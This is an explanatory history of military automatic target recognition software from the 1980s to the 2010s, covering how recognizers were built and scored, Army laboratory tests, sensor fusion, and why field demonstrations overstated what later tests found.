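# Automatic target recognition from laboratory to field, 1980s to 2010s

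## What is automatic target recognition, and how is it scored?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects military targets in sensor data, usually an image from a thermal camera or a radar, and sorts them by type. Its output is a list of vehicles, each with a position and a name. The US military wanted such software because a helicopter crew at night, or an analyst at a ground station, receives more imagery than anyone can study in the time available. From the 1980s to the 2010s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the armed services funded several generations of these programs, called recognizers. Recognizers often scored well on imagery that resembled their training data, and worse when the surroundings, the vehicles, the sensor or the viewing angle changed. The size of the drop depends on what the scores measure.

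### From sensor data to a list of vehicles

*An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (Dudgeon and Lacoss, 1993) describes automatic target recognition as a pipeline. A simple detection routine scans the whole image and keeps only small patches that might hold a vehicle, such as a cluster of bright pixels. A slower recognition routine then examines those patches, rejects any that hold a bush or a shed, and names the rest. Although detection is simpler, it often needs the most computing power because it must search a large area for few targets. Most of what it discards is clutter, meaning real objects such as trees, buildings and civilian cars that are not targets. Noise from the sensor's electronics is a separate problem.

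The software's input depends on the sensor. A forward-looking infrared (FLIR) camera produces a picture in which brightness represents heat. A tank may look brighter or darker than the ground behind it, and often the engine and exhaust glow while much of the hull blends into a background of the same temperature. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces an image like a grainy overhead photograph, except that a vehicle appears as scattered bright points, where metal surfaces reflect the radar pulse straight back, beside a dark radar shadow. At a resolution of 0.3 meters, a seven-meter tank hull is only about two dozen cells long. A high-range-resolution (HRR) profile is a jagged line whose peaks show how strongly the parts of a vehicle at each distance from the radar reflect the pulse.

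Four organizations turn up again and again as sponsors or testers:

- DARPA, the Pentagon's long-range research agency (ARPA for part of the 1990s), paid for much of the work on algorithms.
- The Army's night vision laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, was the main government tester of infrared recognizers.
- The Air Force's Wright Laboratory in Ohio, which became part of the Air Force Research Laboratory in 1997, sponsored recognition research, much of it on radar.
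- MIT Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts designed recognizers and collected data with its own radars and laser sensors.

The Army laboratory's staff also wrote down what "recognize" should mean. Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997), in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs From Image Forming Systems*, reviewed ten years of Army work, during which the Army's count of tested recognizers had passed 75. They set out four levels, each harder than the one before:

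- **Detection:** telling that an object is there, as distinct from background and noise.
- **Classification:** telling its broad class, which for the Army meant whether the vehicle has tracks or wheels.
- **Recognition:** telling what sort of tracked vehicle it is, whether a tank, an armored personnel carrier or a self-propelled gun.
- **Identification:** telling exactly which model it is. Their example is civilian: is the car a Ford, a Chevrolet or a Plymouth?

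The ladder of detection, recognition and identification predates the software and goes back to experiments on human eyesight that John Johnson, an Army engineer at Fort Belvoir, presented in 1958. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) describes the method. Johnson moved a target out to the range at which a trained observer could only just detect it. He then put a striped pattern of the same contrast at the same range and made the stripes finer until the observer could barely tell them apart. The number of stripe pairs that fit across the target's shortest dimension gave the resolution needed for detection, and Johnson repeated the procedure for the harder judgments. Averaged over nine targets, from a jeep to a standing soldier, observers needed about 1 pair for detection, 4 for recognition and 6.4 for identification. Johnson didn't define these levels in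 the paper or publish his raw data. He and Walter Lawson added the level between detection and recognition, which separates tracked from wheeled vehicles, in a second paper in 1974.

The terms used for automatic target recognition came from tests of people looking through night-vision devices, and their meanings never became quite fixed. Dudgeon and Lacoss complained that some writers used "classification", "recognition" and "identification" as synonyms. In one later program on finding people, the software was said to have "identified" a person once it determined that he was carrying a large weapon and not a farm tool or a length of lumber. A 90% recognition rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the recognizer had to distinguish and how many possible answers there were.

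Target recognition systems also differ in who acts on the output. In aided target recognition (AiTR), the software marks a suspected vehicle on a screen and a person decides whether it is one. In fully automatic use, no person checks. The standard example is a missile that searches for its target after launch, picks one and steers into it. Ratches and colleagues judged in 1997 that acceptable autonomous operation was still out of reach and concentrated on the aided kind. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) described the methods of the time as a partnership between the computer and human image analysts. A false report takes up a few seconds of an analyst's attention in aided use, but in a missile it wastes the weapon and may destroy someone's truck.

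### Detections and false alarms

To score a recognizer, evaluators need a list of what was really in the scene, which they call ground truth. They run the recognizer over the imagery and match its reports against the list. Two fractions come out:

Probability of detection = targets correctly reported ÷ targets actually present

False alarm rate = false reports ÷ area searched

For a sensor looking down from the air, the area is in square kilometers. A camera on the ground or in a low helicopter looks toward the horizon, and nobody can say how much ground its picture covers, so evaluators divide by square degrees of view instead. (One square degree is about a square meter at a range of 60 meters.)

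Both fractions depend on how evaluators count hits and false alarms. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists several rules for what counts as a hit. For instance, the reported point may have to fall within a set distance of the true one, or the reported region may have to overlap the vehicle by enough pixels. Evaluators can also excuse a miss on a target that is under camouflage netting or half outside the frame. One rock in a video feed can set off 30 false alarms a second, and evaluators have to decide whether to count them as 30 mistakes or one.

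The precision of the scores also depends on the size of the test. In *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993) evaluated Lincoln Laboratory's radar recognizer on 339 targets and 5 square kilometers of clutter. In a test of that size, each missed vehicle lowers the detection probability by 0.3 percentage points, and each false report raises the false alarm rate by 0.2 per square kilometer. That area is too small to confirm a rate of 0.01 per square kilometer. By the textbook chapter's estimate, evaluators checking a rate of 0.001 would need to know what stands on every part of an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

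The two fractions are also linked. Nearly every recognizer scores each suspicious patch by how target-like it is and reports those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more targets but also reports more bushes. Dougherty (2005), in *Automatic Target Recognition*, the report of a study for the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, explains this with the task of picking the boys out of a group of boys and girls, knowing only their heights. Boys are the targets, girls are the clutter, and height is the score.

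Start with a threshold of 6'3" and call everyone taller a boy. That catches 5% of the boys and none of the girls. Lower the threshold to 6'1" and it catches 20% of the boys, at the price of wrongly reporting 1% of the girls. Keep going and the results look like this:

| Threshold | Boys detected | Girls wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| 6'3" | 5% | 0% |
| 6'1" | 20% | 1% |
| Lowest in the example | 99% | 90% |

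These results can be plotted on a graph with the girls' percentage along the bottom, the boys' up the side, and one point for each threshold. The line through the points is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It shows every combination of detections and false alarms the method can achieve. Choosing a threshold means choosing one point on the curve, so nobody can have the detections from one point with the false alarms from another.

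Dougherty calls any claim that gives a detection rate without a false alarm rate, or the reverse, "meaningless", which seems right. The threshold in the last row of the table detects 99% of boys, but it is useless because it also reports nine girls in ten. A recognizer that reported a target at every pixel would detect 100% of targets. Even a 1% false alarm rate may be a lot when targets are rare. In a hall with ten boys and a thousand girls, the 6'1" threshold would pick out two boys and ten girls.

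Real recognizers face the same trade-off. For radar imagery at 0.3-meter resolution, Dougherty gives two operating points. When the threshold was set to find 90% of targets, recognizers raised about one false alarm per square kilometer. When it was raised so that they found only half the targets, the rate dropped to about 0.02. At a search rate of 4,000 square kilometers an hour, which Dougherty uses in a worked example of wide-area search, this would mean about 4,000 false alarms an hour at the first setting and 80 at the second. Delanoy et al. (1993), in *Machine Intelligent Automatic Recognition of Critical Mobile Targets in Laser Radar Imagery*, explain why false alarms matter in a hunt for mobile missile launchers. The aircraft carries few weapons and has limited time over the area, and the operators can check only a limited number of reports.

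Engineers often plot the curve with false alarms per square kilometer on the horizontal axis instead of a percentage. Calculating a percentage requires counting everything that could have caused a false alarm, and a square kilometer of woodland has no definite number of non-targets.

### One curve, one set of conditions

Dougherty also considers what would happen in the height example if the boys came from the basketball team and the girls from the gymnastics team. The ROC curve would look far better, even though the method would be the same. The curve depends on both the recognizer and the particular collection of targets and backgrounds. Camouflage, bad weather or a busier background lowers it.

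ATR performance depends on many factors that evaluators call operating conditions. They include the vehicle (its variant, its damage, which way the turret points), the surroundings and the sensor (its resolution, the angle from which it looks down). When these change, the scores of targets and clutter shift, so a threshold that gave 90% detection in the test may give a different rate in the field. Testers can't report how hard the background was and let readers adjust, because nobody has found a good measure of clutter that is independent of the target. Ratches and colleagues give the example of the American desert in infrared, which is full of clutter for anyone looking for men, because cacti look like men, but has almost none for anyone looking for vehicles.

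Naming has its own scorecard, the confusion matrix, which sets the true type of each vehicle against the type that the recognizer reported. Ratches and colleagues give this one for recognizers that had to sort vehicles into three types in mild clutter:

| True vehicle | Reported as M60 tank | Reported as M113 personnel carrier | Reported as M35 truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| M60 tank | 67% | 21% | 12% |
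| M113 personnel carrier | 8% | 66% | 27% |
| M35 truck | 18% | 21% | 61% |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal. With equal numbers of each vehicle, the overall score is about 65%, against 33% for guessing. The off-diagonal cells are more informative than the overall score. For example, these recognizers called a personnel carrier a truck 27% of the time and a tank only 8%. The overall score also depends on the mix of vehicles. A recognizer that called everything a truck would score 90% on a convoy of nine trucks and one tank.

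The table leaves out the vehicles that the recognizers missed and those that weren't on the target list, and a commander would want to know about both. Because it covers only detected vehicles, a recognizer can improve its naming score by detecting fewer targets. In Dougherty's radar figures, recognizers correctly named 85% of detected targets when they were finding 90% of all targets, and as many as 95% when they were finding half, because the targets they still found were the easier ones. They therefore found and correctly named about 77% of all targets at the first setting but only about 48% at the second. The table also doesn't show what the recognizers would have called a school bus or any other vehicle off the target list. Careful evaluators deliberately include such vehicles, known as confusers, in the test, but Dougherty thought in 2005 that most ATR development and testing had neglected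 this.

### Training data, test data and sequestered data

Every recognizer is built using example images, called training data. Developers may store images of each vehicle for later comparison, or use them to choose the features and thresholds that separate tanks from trucks. The images have to show each vehicle from many angles and in many states. Collecting them is often the largest cost of building a recognizer, because the developers or their sponsors have to pay for flight hours and a test range, and sometimes rent foreign tanks with drivers.

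Evaluators test a recognizer on images that weren't used to train it, because a program that had merely stored its training images would score perfectly on them. But a developer who runs the test set, adjusts a threshold, and runs it again is gradually fitting the recognizer to the test, even without adding any test images to the training set. To prevent this, developers hand over their software to an outside evaluator, who runs it on sequestered data that the developers never see. The radar figures above came from tests of this kind.

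Sequestering the test images stops a developer from tuning to the answers, but it doesn't make the test resemble a war. If the hidden images show the same vehicles, at the same site, in the same week as the training images, a high score is valid only for a narrow range of conditions. People disagree about how different the training and test images should be. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives training on night imagery and testing on day imagery as a typical example of an unfair test. That is a reasonable complaint in a contest between companies, but it is less persuasive to a buyer, because an enemy decides which vehicles to send, how to hide them and when to move them without regard to the training set.

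## How did infrared recognizers fare in Army laboratory tests?

From the early 1980s, the Army's night vision laboratory at Fort Belvoir tested almost every target-recognition processor that the Defense Department developed. In easy scenes, the early recognizers found no more than 70% of the vehicles and identified the type of vehicle little better than chance. By the early 1990s, recognizers found about 80% in slightly harder scenes and could usually distinguish a tank from a truck. But in a direct comparison, they raised about 35 times as many false alarms as people who looked at the same images. The gains came after designers stopped tracing the outline of each vehicle and started comparing the vehicle with stored pictures.

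### Recognition by outline

Most recognizers of the early 1980s processed a FLIR image in the same sequence of steps, which Bhanu (1986) set out in *Automatic Target Recognition: State of the Art Survey*. The Army's night vision laboratory had paid for forerunners in the 1970s. Soland, Narendra and colleagues (1978) described one at Honeywell in *Prototype Automatic Target Screener*. Milgram and Rosenfeld described another from the University of Maryland in *Object Detection in Infrared Images*, and DARPA also supported the Maryland work.

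The recognizer first cleaned up the image. A common filter replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbors, which removes isolated bright specks without blurring the edges of objects.

It then searched for spots that stood out from their surroundings. It slid a pair of nested rectangles across the image, the inner one about the size of a vehicle and the outer one forming a frame of background around it, and compared the brightness of the two regions. Schachter, in *A Survey and Evaluation of FLIR Target Detection/Segmentation Algorithms*, a study at Westinghouse Electric, gives one version of the comparison as a standard statistical test:

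t = k × (average inside − average in the frame) ÷ √(U + V)

U and V are the sums of the squared differences between each pixel and the average of its own region, and k depends only on the number of pixels. Because the formula divides by the spread, the same difference in brightness counts for more against smooth sand than against mottled woodland. In Schachter's example, with ten pixels in one region and six in the other, the recognizer reports a candidate when t is above 2.145 or below −2.145. Random variation alone will produce a value outside that range 5% of the time. Even a small image of 128 by 128 pixels has more than 16,000 positions for the rectangles, so a 5% error rate would produce hundreds of false candidates. Designers had to set the threshold much higher or rely on later steps to remove the false candidates.

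The rectangles also had to be the right size. A tank two kilometers away looks half as wide as a tank one kilometer away, and a FLIR camera doesn't measure distance. Crews usually got the range to the center of the view from another instrument, and the software could estimate the range to other points by assuming, for instance, that the ground was flat.

The recognizer ran an edge finder around each candidate to mark places where brightness changed sharply. It joined the edge fragments into a closed line, then set every pixel inside the line to one and every pixel outside to zero. This step, called segmentation, turned a patch of thermal image into a silhouette.

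The recognizer then measured the silhouette. Typical measurements, called features, were its perimeter, the ratio of its height to its length, the ratio of its area to its perimeter, and its moments, which summarize how the area spreads around the center. A statistical classifier compared these numbers with those from the training images. In the common "nearest neighbor" version, it found the few training objects with the most similar numbers, and if most of them were trucks, it reported a truck.

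Each step depended on the one before it. An edge finder might outline a tank's hot engine but leave out the cooler hull, and the classifier would then receive measurements of the engine instead of the whole tank. Ratches and colleagues found that outlines were also sensitive to noise, viewing angle, differences between vehicles and partial concealment.

Finding and outlining vehicles was hard even when programs did not have to identify them. Schachter compared a range of methods on 50 FLIR images from the three services and allowed no adjustments to a program during its final run. A detector that looked for edges on opposite sides of a vehicle-shaped blob found 67% of the targets, with 0.69 false alarms per target. A program that General Motors had developed for robot vision found only half. It traced the vehicles it found very accurately, but it sometimes missed two neighboring vehicles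 and reported a single one halfway between them. The best method found 88% of the targets. The sample was effectively smaller than 50 images, because 20 of them each consisted of one small picture repeated four times in mirror image.

Bhanu concluded in 1986 that developers had reported good classification results on very limited data, but that their recognizers had been only partly successful in practice and had produced many false alarms. The government's own tests supported his conclusion.

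### Recognition by template

In the late 1980s designers began to stop using the outline. Ratches and colleagues describe a two-stage replacement. The first stage kept the nested rectangles but only marked every object that was about the right size and had some minimum contrast, whether it was a tank or a boulder. Each marked patch is called a region of interest.

The second stage compared the patch with stored pictures of each target, called templates, after adjusting for distance and viewing angle. The software subtracted each template from the patch pixel by pixel, squared the differences and averaged them. It identified the vehicle as the one whose template gave the smallest average, and it could reject the patch if even that average was too large.

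Template matching doesn't need a closed outline. If a tank's hull fades into the background but its engine, wheels and turret are visible, those parts can still line up with the template. But the method requires a large library. Storing eight vehicles at every five degrees of rotation would take 576 templates, before accounting for hot and cold engines.

Some designers organized the template library so that the software didn't have to compare every image patch with every template. They used a computer model of each vehicle to generate silhouettes from many angles and grouped the similar ones. They then chose small probes, such as a check for an edge at a certain place, that separated one group from another. The probes formed a decision tree, so the result of each probe determined which one the software ran next. This was an early step toward model-based recognition, in which software predicts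 a target's appearance from its geometry.

### A battlefield at 1:400

To give every developer's software the same problem, the Army laboratory used a model landscape at a scale of 400 to 1, on which a seven-meter tank is about 1.75 centimeters long. Staff hand-painted the model vehicles, rocks and trees to imitate how warm the real ones would look to a thermal camera. They filmed the model with a silicon television camera, which responds to visible and near-infrared light but not to heat, and swapped black and white in the video. The result looked like FLIR imagery, and the staff ran recognizers designed for thermal images on it.

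With the board, evaluators could repeat a scene exactly years later with a new recognizer, or change one thing at a time, such as a tank's contrast with the ground behind it. In a field test, the weather, vehicles and time of day all change at once, so it's hard to tell whether a better score came from better software or cooler weather.

*Removing the ATR performance evaluation bottleneck* (Walters, 1990) describes the computer tools that supported the tests, which gave staff ready access to the true target positions and to a processor's intermediate and final decisions. With the intermediate decisions, an evaluator could check whether a recognizer had overlooked a tank or had found it and then rejected it. *AutoSPEC image evaluation laboratory* (Brown, Webb and colleagues, 1991) reports that by 1991 the laboratory was upgrading its cameras, optics and instruments.

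Besides detections and false alarms, staff measured consistency, meaning how often a recognizer gave the same answer on successive frames that differed only in noise.

Ratches and colleagues say that the board was intended only as a baseline for comparing algorithms, not as a measure of absolute performance. In several experiments, though, recognizers had performed statistically the same on board images and on matching thermal images. An 80% detection rate on the board is weak evidence that a helicopter crew's recognizer would find 80% of an enemy's vehicles, because the board contained only the vehicles, backgrounds and heat patterns that the staff had chosen.

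The published record also has gaps, because some developers of the roughly 75 recognizers restricted what the Army could disclose and much of the data went into classified papers. The open results mostly describe types of algorithm and don't name products.

### What changed between 1984 and 1992

The recognizers the laboratory tested in 1984 and 1986 were statistical classifiers of the older kind. They detected targets well, but they were only about as accurate as random guessing at sorting vehicles into tanks, personnel carriers and trucks. They also raised so many false alarms that the laboratory tested them only on backgrounds without clutter. When early recognizers faced low clutter, they detected no more than 70% of targets.

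From 1988 the laboratory tested template matchers in scenes with enough clutter to challenge them, and by 1992 it was also testing the first model-based recognizers. Detection reached about 80% in low to medium clutter. Naming target types improved most, from chance to roughly two-thirds correct when there were three types to choose from. The false alarm rate fell but stayed high.

The laboratory's chart of progress over these years starts with tests that had no clutter and ends with tests that had some. The later recognizers did better on a harder test, so the chart probably understates how much the software improved. The problem was still narrow, with three vehicle types, medium contrast and low clutter.

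Two other experiments on the board tested how quickly performance fell as the images became harder. One varied the signal-to-noise ratio, defined here as the difference in brightness between the target and its immediate background, divided by the sensor's random noise. The eight recognizers tested worked in very different ways, and included template matchers, a statistical classifier, two early model-based programs and an optical device that compared images. Detection leveled off for all of them once the ratio passed about five, a number for which Ratches and colleagues had no theoretical explanation. Some recognizers kept finding targets at lower ratios, but only because their designers had set loose thresholds and accepted many false alarms.

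The other experiment ran a template matcher with templates of ten targets at three levels of clutter. Detection fell as the resolution got coarser. In heavy clutter it was also worse at the finest resolution, because the software couldn't separate the edge of the vehicle from nearby objects. Clutter cut the peak detection rate by up to 40%. For a recognizer that finds 80% of targets in the open, a loss of that size would leave 40% if the figure means percentage points, or 48% if it means a proportion. Clutter also had a severe effect on false alarms.

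Because there was no measure of clutter, trained observers judged by eye whether each scene had low, medium or high clutter, so nobody could tell which of the three results applied to a place such as a valley in Germany.

### People and recognizers on the same images

Walters also gave the same imagery to human observers and to a set of recognizers, in fairly easy clutter. Ratches and colleagues report the average and the range for each group:

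| Measure | Recognizers, mean (range) | People, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | 0.688 (0.604–0.869) | 0.683 (0.520–0.833) |
| False alarms per square degree | 8.195 (3.532–13.323) | 0.234 (0.017–0.900) |
| Correct name, three types | 0.705 (0.541–0.732) | 0.663 (0.343–0.798) |
| Correct name, eight types | 0.289 (0.268–0.353) | 0.586 (0.298–0.814) |

Ratches and colleagues conclude that people and recognizers were about equal at detection, which is generous to the recognizers given their false alarms. Over a view of ten square degrees, the average recognizer would have marked about 82 false targets, and the average person two or three. Even the recognizer with the fewest false alarms raised almost four times as many as the worst human observer.

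The two groups probably weren't using the same threshold for reporting a target either. Ratches and colleagues note that experimenters had traditionally told human observers to respond only when they were very sure. Observers who reported every suspicious shape would presumably have found more of the vehicles. Turner (1995), in a report for the Air Force's Armstrong Laboratory, argued that evaluators needed to use common measures for human operators and recognizers before they could compare the two efficiently.

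The recognizers named targets as accurately as people did when there were three types. With eight types, they were right 29% of the time, compared with 59% for people and 12.5% for guessing. In the eight-type test, the recognizers correctly identified the M60 tank 17% of the time and mistook it for an M163, an anti-aircraft gun on a personnel carrier's chassis, 19% of the time. People identified the M60 correctly 77% of the time. They had the most trouble with the M163, which they mistook for an M2 Bradley in a quarter of cases, whereas the recognizers tended to report it as a personnel carrier or a Humvee. Ratches and colleagues suggest that people and software may have been using different features of the image.

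A person using the recognizer as an aid can catch many of its errors if the two make different mistakes, but only by checking each report. At eight false alarms per square degree, that checking could take longer than searching the scene without help.

A later Army study, *Comparison of human observer and algorithmic target detection* (Weber, 2005), avoided the problem of unequal thresholds by comparing whole ROC curves instead of performance at one threshold. It used FLIR images of vehicles in natural, nonurban clutter, ranging from easy to very difficult for people to spot. The software combined several contrast-like measures and was the night vision laboratory's benchmark for evaluating other algorithms.

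The detector found most of the same targets as the people did, but it produced many more false alarms at any useful level of performance. Its confidence scores were also a poor guide to which detections were correct. This is a serious defect for an operator, because raising the threshold then removes good reports along with bad ones. People's previous experience with this kind of task didn't predict their performance well, and combining their answers by majority vote cut false alarms significantly. Weber tested a benchmark, not the best recognizer of 2005, so the gap may have been smaller for better software.

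### Adding a second sensor

By the 1990s, Ratches and colleagues thought that better infrared cameras would bring only small gains, because the cameras were already close to the physical limits on sharpness and sensitivity. They put more hope in sensor fusion, which combines data from different kinds of sensor. A warm rock and a warm tank may look alike in infrared, but with a distance measurement, for example, the recognizer can calculate an object's real size and discard anything too small or too large to be a vehicle.

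Engineers can combine sensor data at several stages of recognition. In decision fusion, each sensor has its own recognizer, and the system combines their decisions by vote. In feature fusion, the software uses measurements from all the sensors together to classify each object once. Rockwell International's *Multi-Sensor Feature Level Fusion* (1991) reports on a program that tried feature fusion with sensors that included a FLIR camera and a 94-gigahertz radar.

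The Army later tested feature fusion with images from an aircraft that carried a FLIR camera, a laser radar and a 35-gigahertz millimeter-wave radar, with the data aligned pixel by pixel. In one test, over desert at various times of day and night, the evaluators ran the recognizer on FLIR alone, FLIR with laser radar, and FLIR with millimeter-wave radar. Adding a second sensor significantly improved detection and recognition and reduced the false alarm rate by almost a factor of ten.

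In another test, over farmland and wooded lots, the evaluators compared FLIR alone, radar alone and the two together. Using both improved detection and recognition somewhat and again greatly reduced false alarms.

These results came from real scenes rather than the terrain board, so they are more relevant to the field. But the published curves for the desert test plot false alarms on a normalized scale, which shows the ratio between the sensors but not how many false alarms an operator would have faced. Ratches and colleagues warn against concluding that fusion had eliminated false alarms, and they leave further details to the classified literature. A tenfold cut in the terrain-board average of 8.2 false alarms per square degree would still leave about 0.8, more than three times the human average, though this is only a rough guide because it combines two different tests.

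The extra sensors also had a drawback. Unlike a FLIR camera, which only receives, radars and lasers transmit signals, and Bhanu had warned in 1986 that an enemy could detect or jam them.

Ratches returned to the subject in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (2011), but gave no figures for the current state of the art because they were classified. He judged that aided recognition was useful in low clutter but produced an unacceptable number of false alarms in medium to heavy clutter. Recognizers did somewhat better from the air, because the range can be worked out from the altitude and fewer objects on the ground look like vehicles from above.

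Ratches also reported that a person working with a recognizer could find targets about ten times faster than a person working alone. But he wrote that in a ground battle, false alarms could be frequent enough that the operator would switch the recognizer off. A crew that fired at a false target would also give away its own position.

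## Why did demonstrations and test ranges promise more than later tests found?

The Army's laboratory tested recognizers that other organizations had built, but sponsors also heard claims from demonstrations, which the company selling the software often helped to plan and run. Demonstrations could overstate a recognizer's ability without anyone cheating, because conditions on a test range were usually easier than those on a battlefield, and the range usually held too few vehicles for a good score to prove much.

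### How a test range helps the recognizer

Suppose a company parks five vehicles on a desert range, photographs them from the air on Monday to train its recognizer, and flies over them again on Thursday for the demonstration. The recognizer may find them by their dents or a missing side panel, having learned nothing about other vehicles of the same types. The vehicles also stand in the open, so the demonstration doesn't test whether the recognizer can find one partly hidden by trees.

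The staff also know where they parked the vehicles. Even if they never give the software those locations, they can choose a flight path with a clear view, enter the exact distance so that the stored templates are the right size, and search only that part of the range. A small search area is fair for some purposes. Dougherty points out that by the time a weapon attacks, someone has already narrowed the search so far that false alarms are unlikely. But a recognizer that has to search a whole valley doesn't have this advantage.

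Engineers can also tune the threshold on the range's own data. Suppose the flight produces scores for 100 bushes and rocks. If the engineers then set the threshold just above the highest score, the demonstration will have no false alarms, whatever the quality of the software. But the next bush or rock from the same landscape has a 1 in 101 chance of outscoring all the others, because each of the 101 is equally likely to have the highest score. A thousand more objects would produce about ten false alarms, even if the new terrain resembled the range.

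The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists advantages that one competitor may have over another. A company that built the sensor can tune it and the recognizer together. Another may have influence over the test site and the choice of targets, or may have taken the test more often on the same data. A joint working group of government and industry drew up shared test rules that could limit some of these advantages. But even a fair test can leave out field conditions. The chapter's examples include aircraft vibration and dead bugs on the window in front of the camera.

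Rockwell International published its fusion program's detection and identification results on the training imagery. It noted that image quality measures suggested the recognizer should do better on that imagery than on the test imagery, but a sponsor who saw only the scores would have expected too much.

Northrop tested its own image-processing software on an aircraft for the Army Missile Command. One aim, according to the final report, *Advanced Sensor Signal Processor*, was to demonstrate the software's robustness. A team with that aim has less reason to look for conditions that make the software fail than a team trying to measure its limits.

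### What a perfect score proves

A recognizer with a true success rate of p has a p²⁰ chance of correctly naming 20 vehicles out of 20. One that is right 90% of the time would get a perfect score in about 12% of such demonstrations.

To find how low the true rate could plausibly be, statisticians commonly look for the rate at which the result would happen only 5% of the time. Solving p²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.86. So a perfect score on 20 vehicles still allows for a recognizer that gets one vehicle in seven wrong. The same calculation for other perfect scores gives:

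| Result | Lowest plausible true rate (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 3 out of 3 | 37% |
| 10 out of 10 | 74% |
| 20 out of 20 | 86% |
| 59 out of 59 | 95% |
| 299 out of 299 | 99% |

To show a true success rate of at least 95%, a recognizer needs 59 successes with no failures, or 92 with one failure.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent, which is rarely true on a range. Twenty images of four tanks, taken minutes apart, are closer to four trials than to twenty. If the recognizer always succeeds or fails on all the images of a given tank, a perfect score only shows that the true success rate is above 47%.

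A small demonstration also can't establish a low false alarm rate. If false alarms occur at random at an average rate of r per square kilometer, the chance of seeing none in an area of A square kilometers is e^(−rA). Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/A, so a demonstration with no false alarms over 3 square kilometers still allows for a true rate of about one per square kilometer. Dougherty gave that same rate for radar recognizers that found 90% of targets, so the demonstration couldn't distinguish a remarkable recognizer from an ordinary one. To show a rate below 0.01 per square kilometer, the evaluators would have to search 300 square kilometers without a false alarm.

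Reporting only the best run makes the numbers even less reliable. A recognizer with a true detection rate of 80% will find at least 18 of 20 targets about 21% of the time. If its developer makes five independent runs and shows the sponsor only the best one, the sponsor has a 68% chance of seeing a detection rate of 90% or better. The sponsor can correct for this only if it knows how many runs there were.

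These calculations account only for chance. The bound applies only to conditions like those of the test, so a recognizer could pass 299 trials on one desert range and still fail in a German forest.

### Three programs and their promises

The clearest contrast between developers' claims and independent results comes from the Army laboratory's tests in the 1980s. For individual weapons programs, the promises are easier to document than the later results.

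LANTIRN was an Air Force program for a pair of pods that let fighter pilots navigate and attack at night. In *The Air Force LANTIRN Program Must Surmount Some Formidable Difficulties* (1982), the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that the costs assumed in the Air Force's studies had more than tripled and that the program had skipped the early stages of the purchasing process, where officials might have weighed the risks. These criticisms were of the whole system, not the target recognizer in particular.

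The targeting pod was meant to include a recognizer. *Fighting Around the Clock*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described the pod as having the space and electrical fittings for one, but no recognizer yet. Haystead (1992), in *Autonomous Weapons*, reported that the Air Force had dropped the feature because the technology wasn't good enough at the time.

By then Martin Marietta, which made the pods, was promoting a simpler replacement. It would mark a target on the pilot's display with a letter, such as T for tank, and leave the exact model and the decision to the pilot. The company's head of LANTIRN business development told Haystead that it had flown "some very successful flight tests over the last two years." The Air Force planned its own test, flying a standard pod with and without the new software to measure how much it helped the pilot. The comparison made this a much better test,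 but Haystead wrote before the results were in.

The most ambitious program Haystead described was DARPA's Thirsty Saber, which aimed to produce a cruise missile that could search several square kilometers for over an hour, find targets by itself and drop munitions on them. Texas Instruments, one of two companies competing to supply the electronics, proposed using a thermal camera to find warm blobs and a laser radar to measure their shape. The laser would take about 100 distance readings across each blob, and the software would rotate the resulting shape and compare it with models of vehicles.

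A Texas Instruments manager said that adding a second sensor gave "orders of magnitude improvement in false-alarm rate", which would mean at least a hundredfold reduction. He said this more than a year before DARPA's planned flight tests, and a commander can't tell from a ratio how many false alarms would remain. When the Army tested a thermal camera with a laser radar over desert, the false-alarm rate fell by a little under tenfold. The Army used a different recognizer and different scenes, so its result doesn't disprove the company's claim, but it is a more realistic guide to what a second sensor could do.

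The journalist Haystead wrote that the technology for robust autonomous weapons already existed and that the remaining barrier was the cost of the processors. Five years later, the Army's reviewers still considered acceptable autonomous operation out of reach. Chuck Heber, deputy director of the DARPA office in charge of Thirsty Saber, was more careful than Haystead. He said that the data so far looked "pretty good" but that his office needed much more, and that the algorithms had to be flawless before anyone fielded them.

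LOCAAS, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, was a small flying munition that used laser radar to search for its own targets. *ATD Success*, a briefing slide from the program, lists three successful guided flights. In the first, the target was a Scud missile launcher among objects that could be mistaken for it. In the second, it was the same type of launcher without its missile, and in the third, an air defense target in a realistic group of vehicles.

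Including confusers made these flights harder than a simple range demonstration. But the slide doesn't give the number of attempts, and it may list goals instead of results, since other items are worded as tasks, such as "Validate Unit Production Costs". Even three successes in three attempts would only show that the true rate was above 37%.

Neither Haystead's article nor the slide includes an independent test of the same software, so they can't show how far any of these recognizers fell short. They do show that developers and sponsors made confident statements based on very little evidence.

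A test can become easier with the approval of outside reviewers. In missile defense, where software had to tell a warhead from decoys, the program manager reduced the number of decoys planned for the intercept tests after an independent panel recommended it, according to GAO's *Missile Defense*. A separate team spent two months assessing the software, which the company TRW had written, and found some weaknesses. The team still predicted that the software would succeed in a future intercept if the target objects deployed as expected. That may have been a reasonable prediction for a test, in which the testers supply the targets, but in a war the enemy would supply them.

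### Why developers start with easy tests

Developers have a good argument for controlled tests because testers can change one condition at a time, as on the Army's terrain board, and see what caused a failure. *Definitions and Performance Measures* explains that, to show sunlight lowers performance, testers need to find a drop by day that disappears at night, with everything else the same. They can then test each hour of the day, with and without cloud. This is possible only when someone controls the vehicles and the site.

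Easy tests also save money. A recognizer that can't find a tank on open sand doesn't need an expensive trial in a forest. Field trials are also easily disrupted, and the chapter gives a firsthand account of tests where dozens of people went home because one piece of equipment broke. The services sometimes shared the expense. Haystead describes Chicken Little, a joint program at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida that let many weapons programs share flight and warhead tests, including some programs that otherwise couldn't have tested at all.

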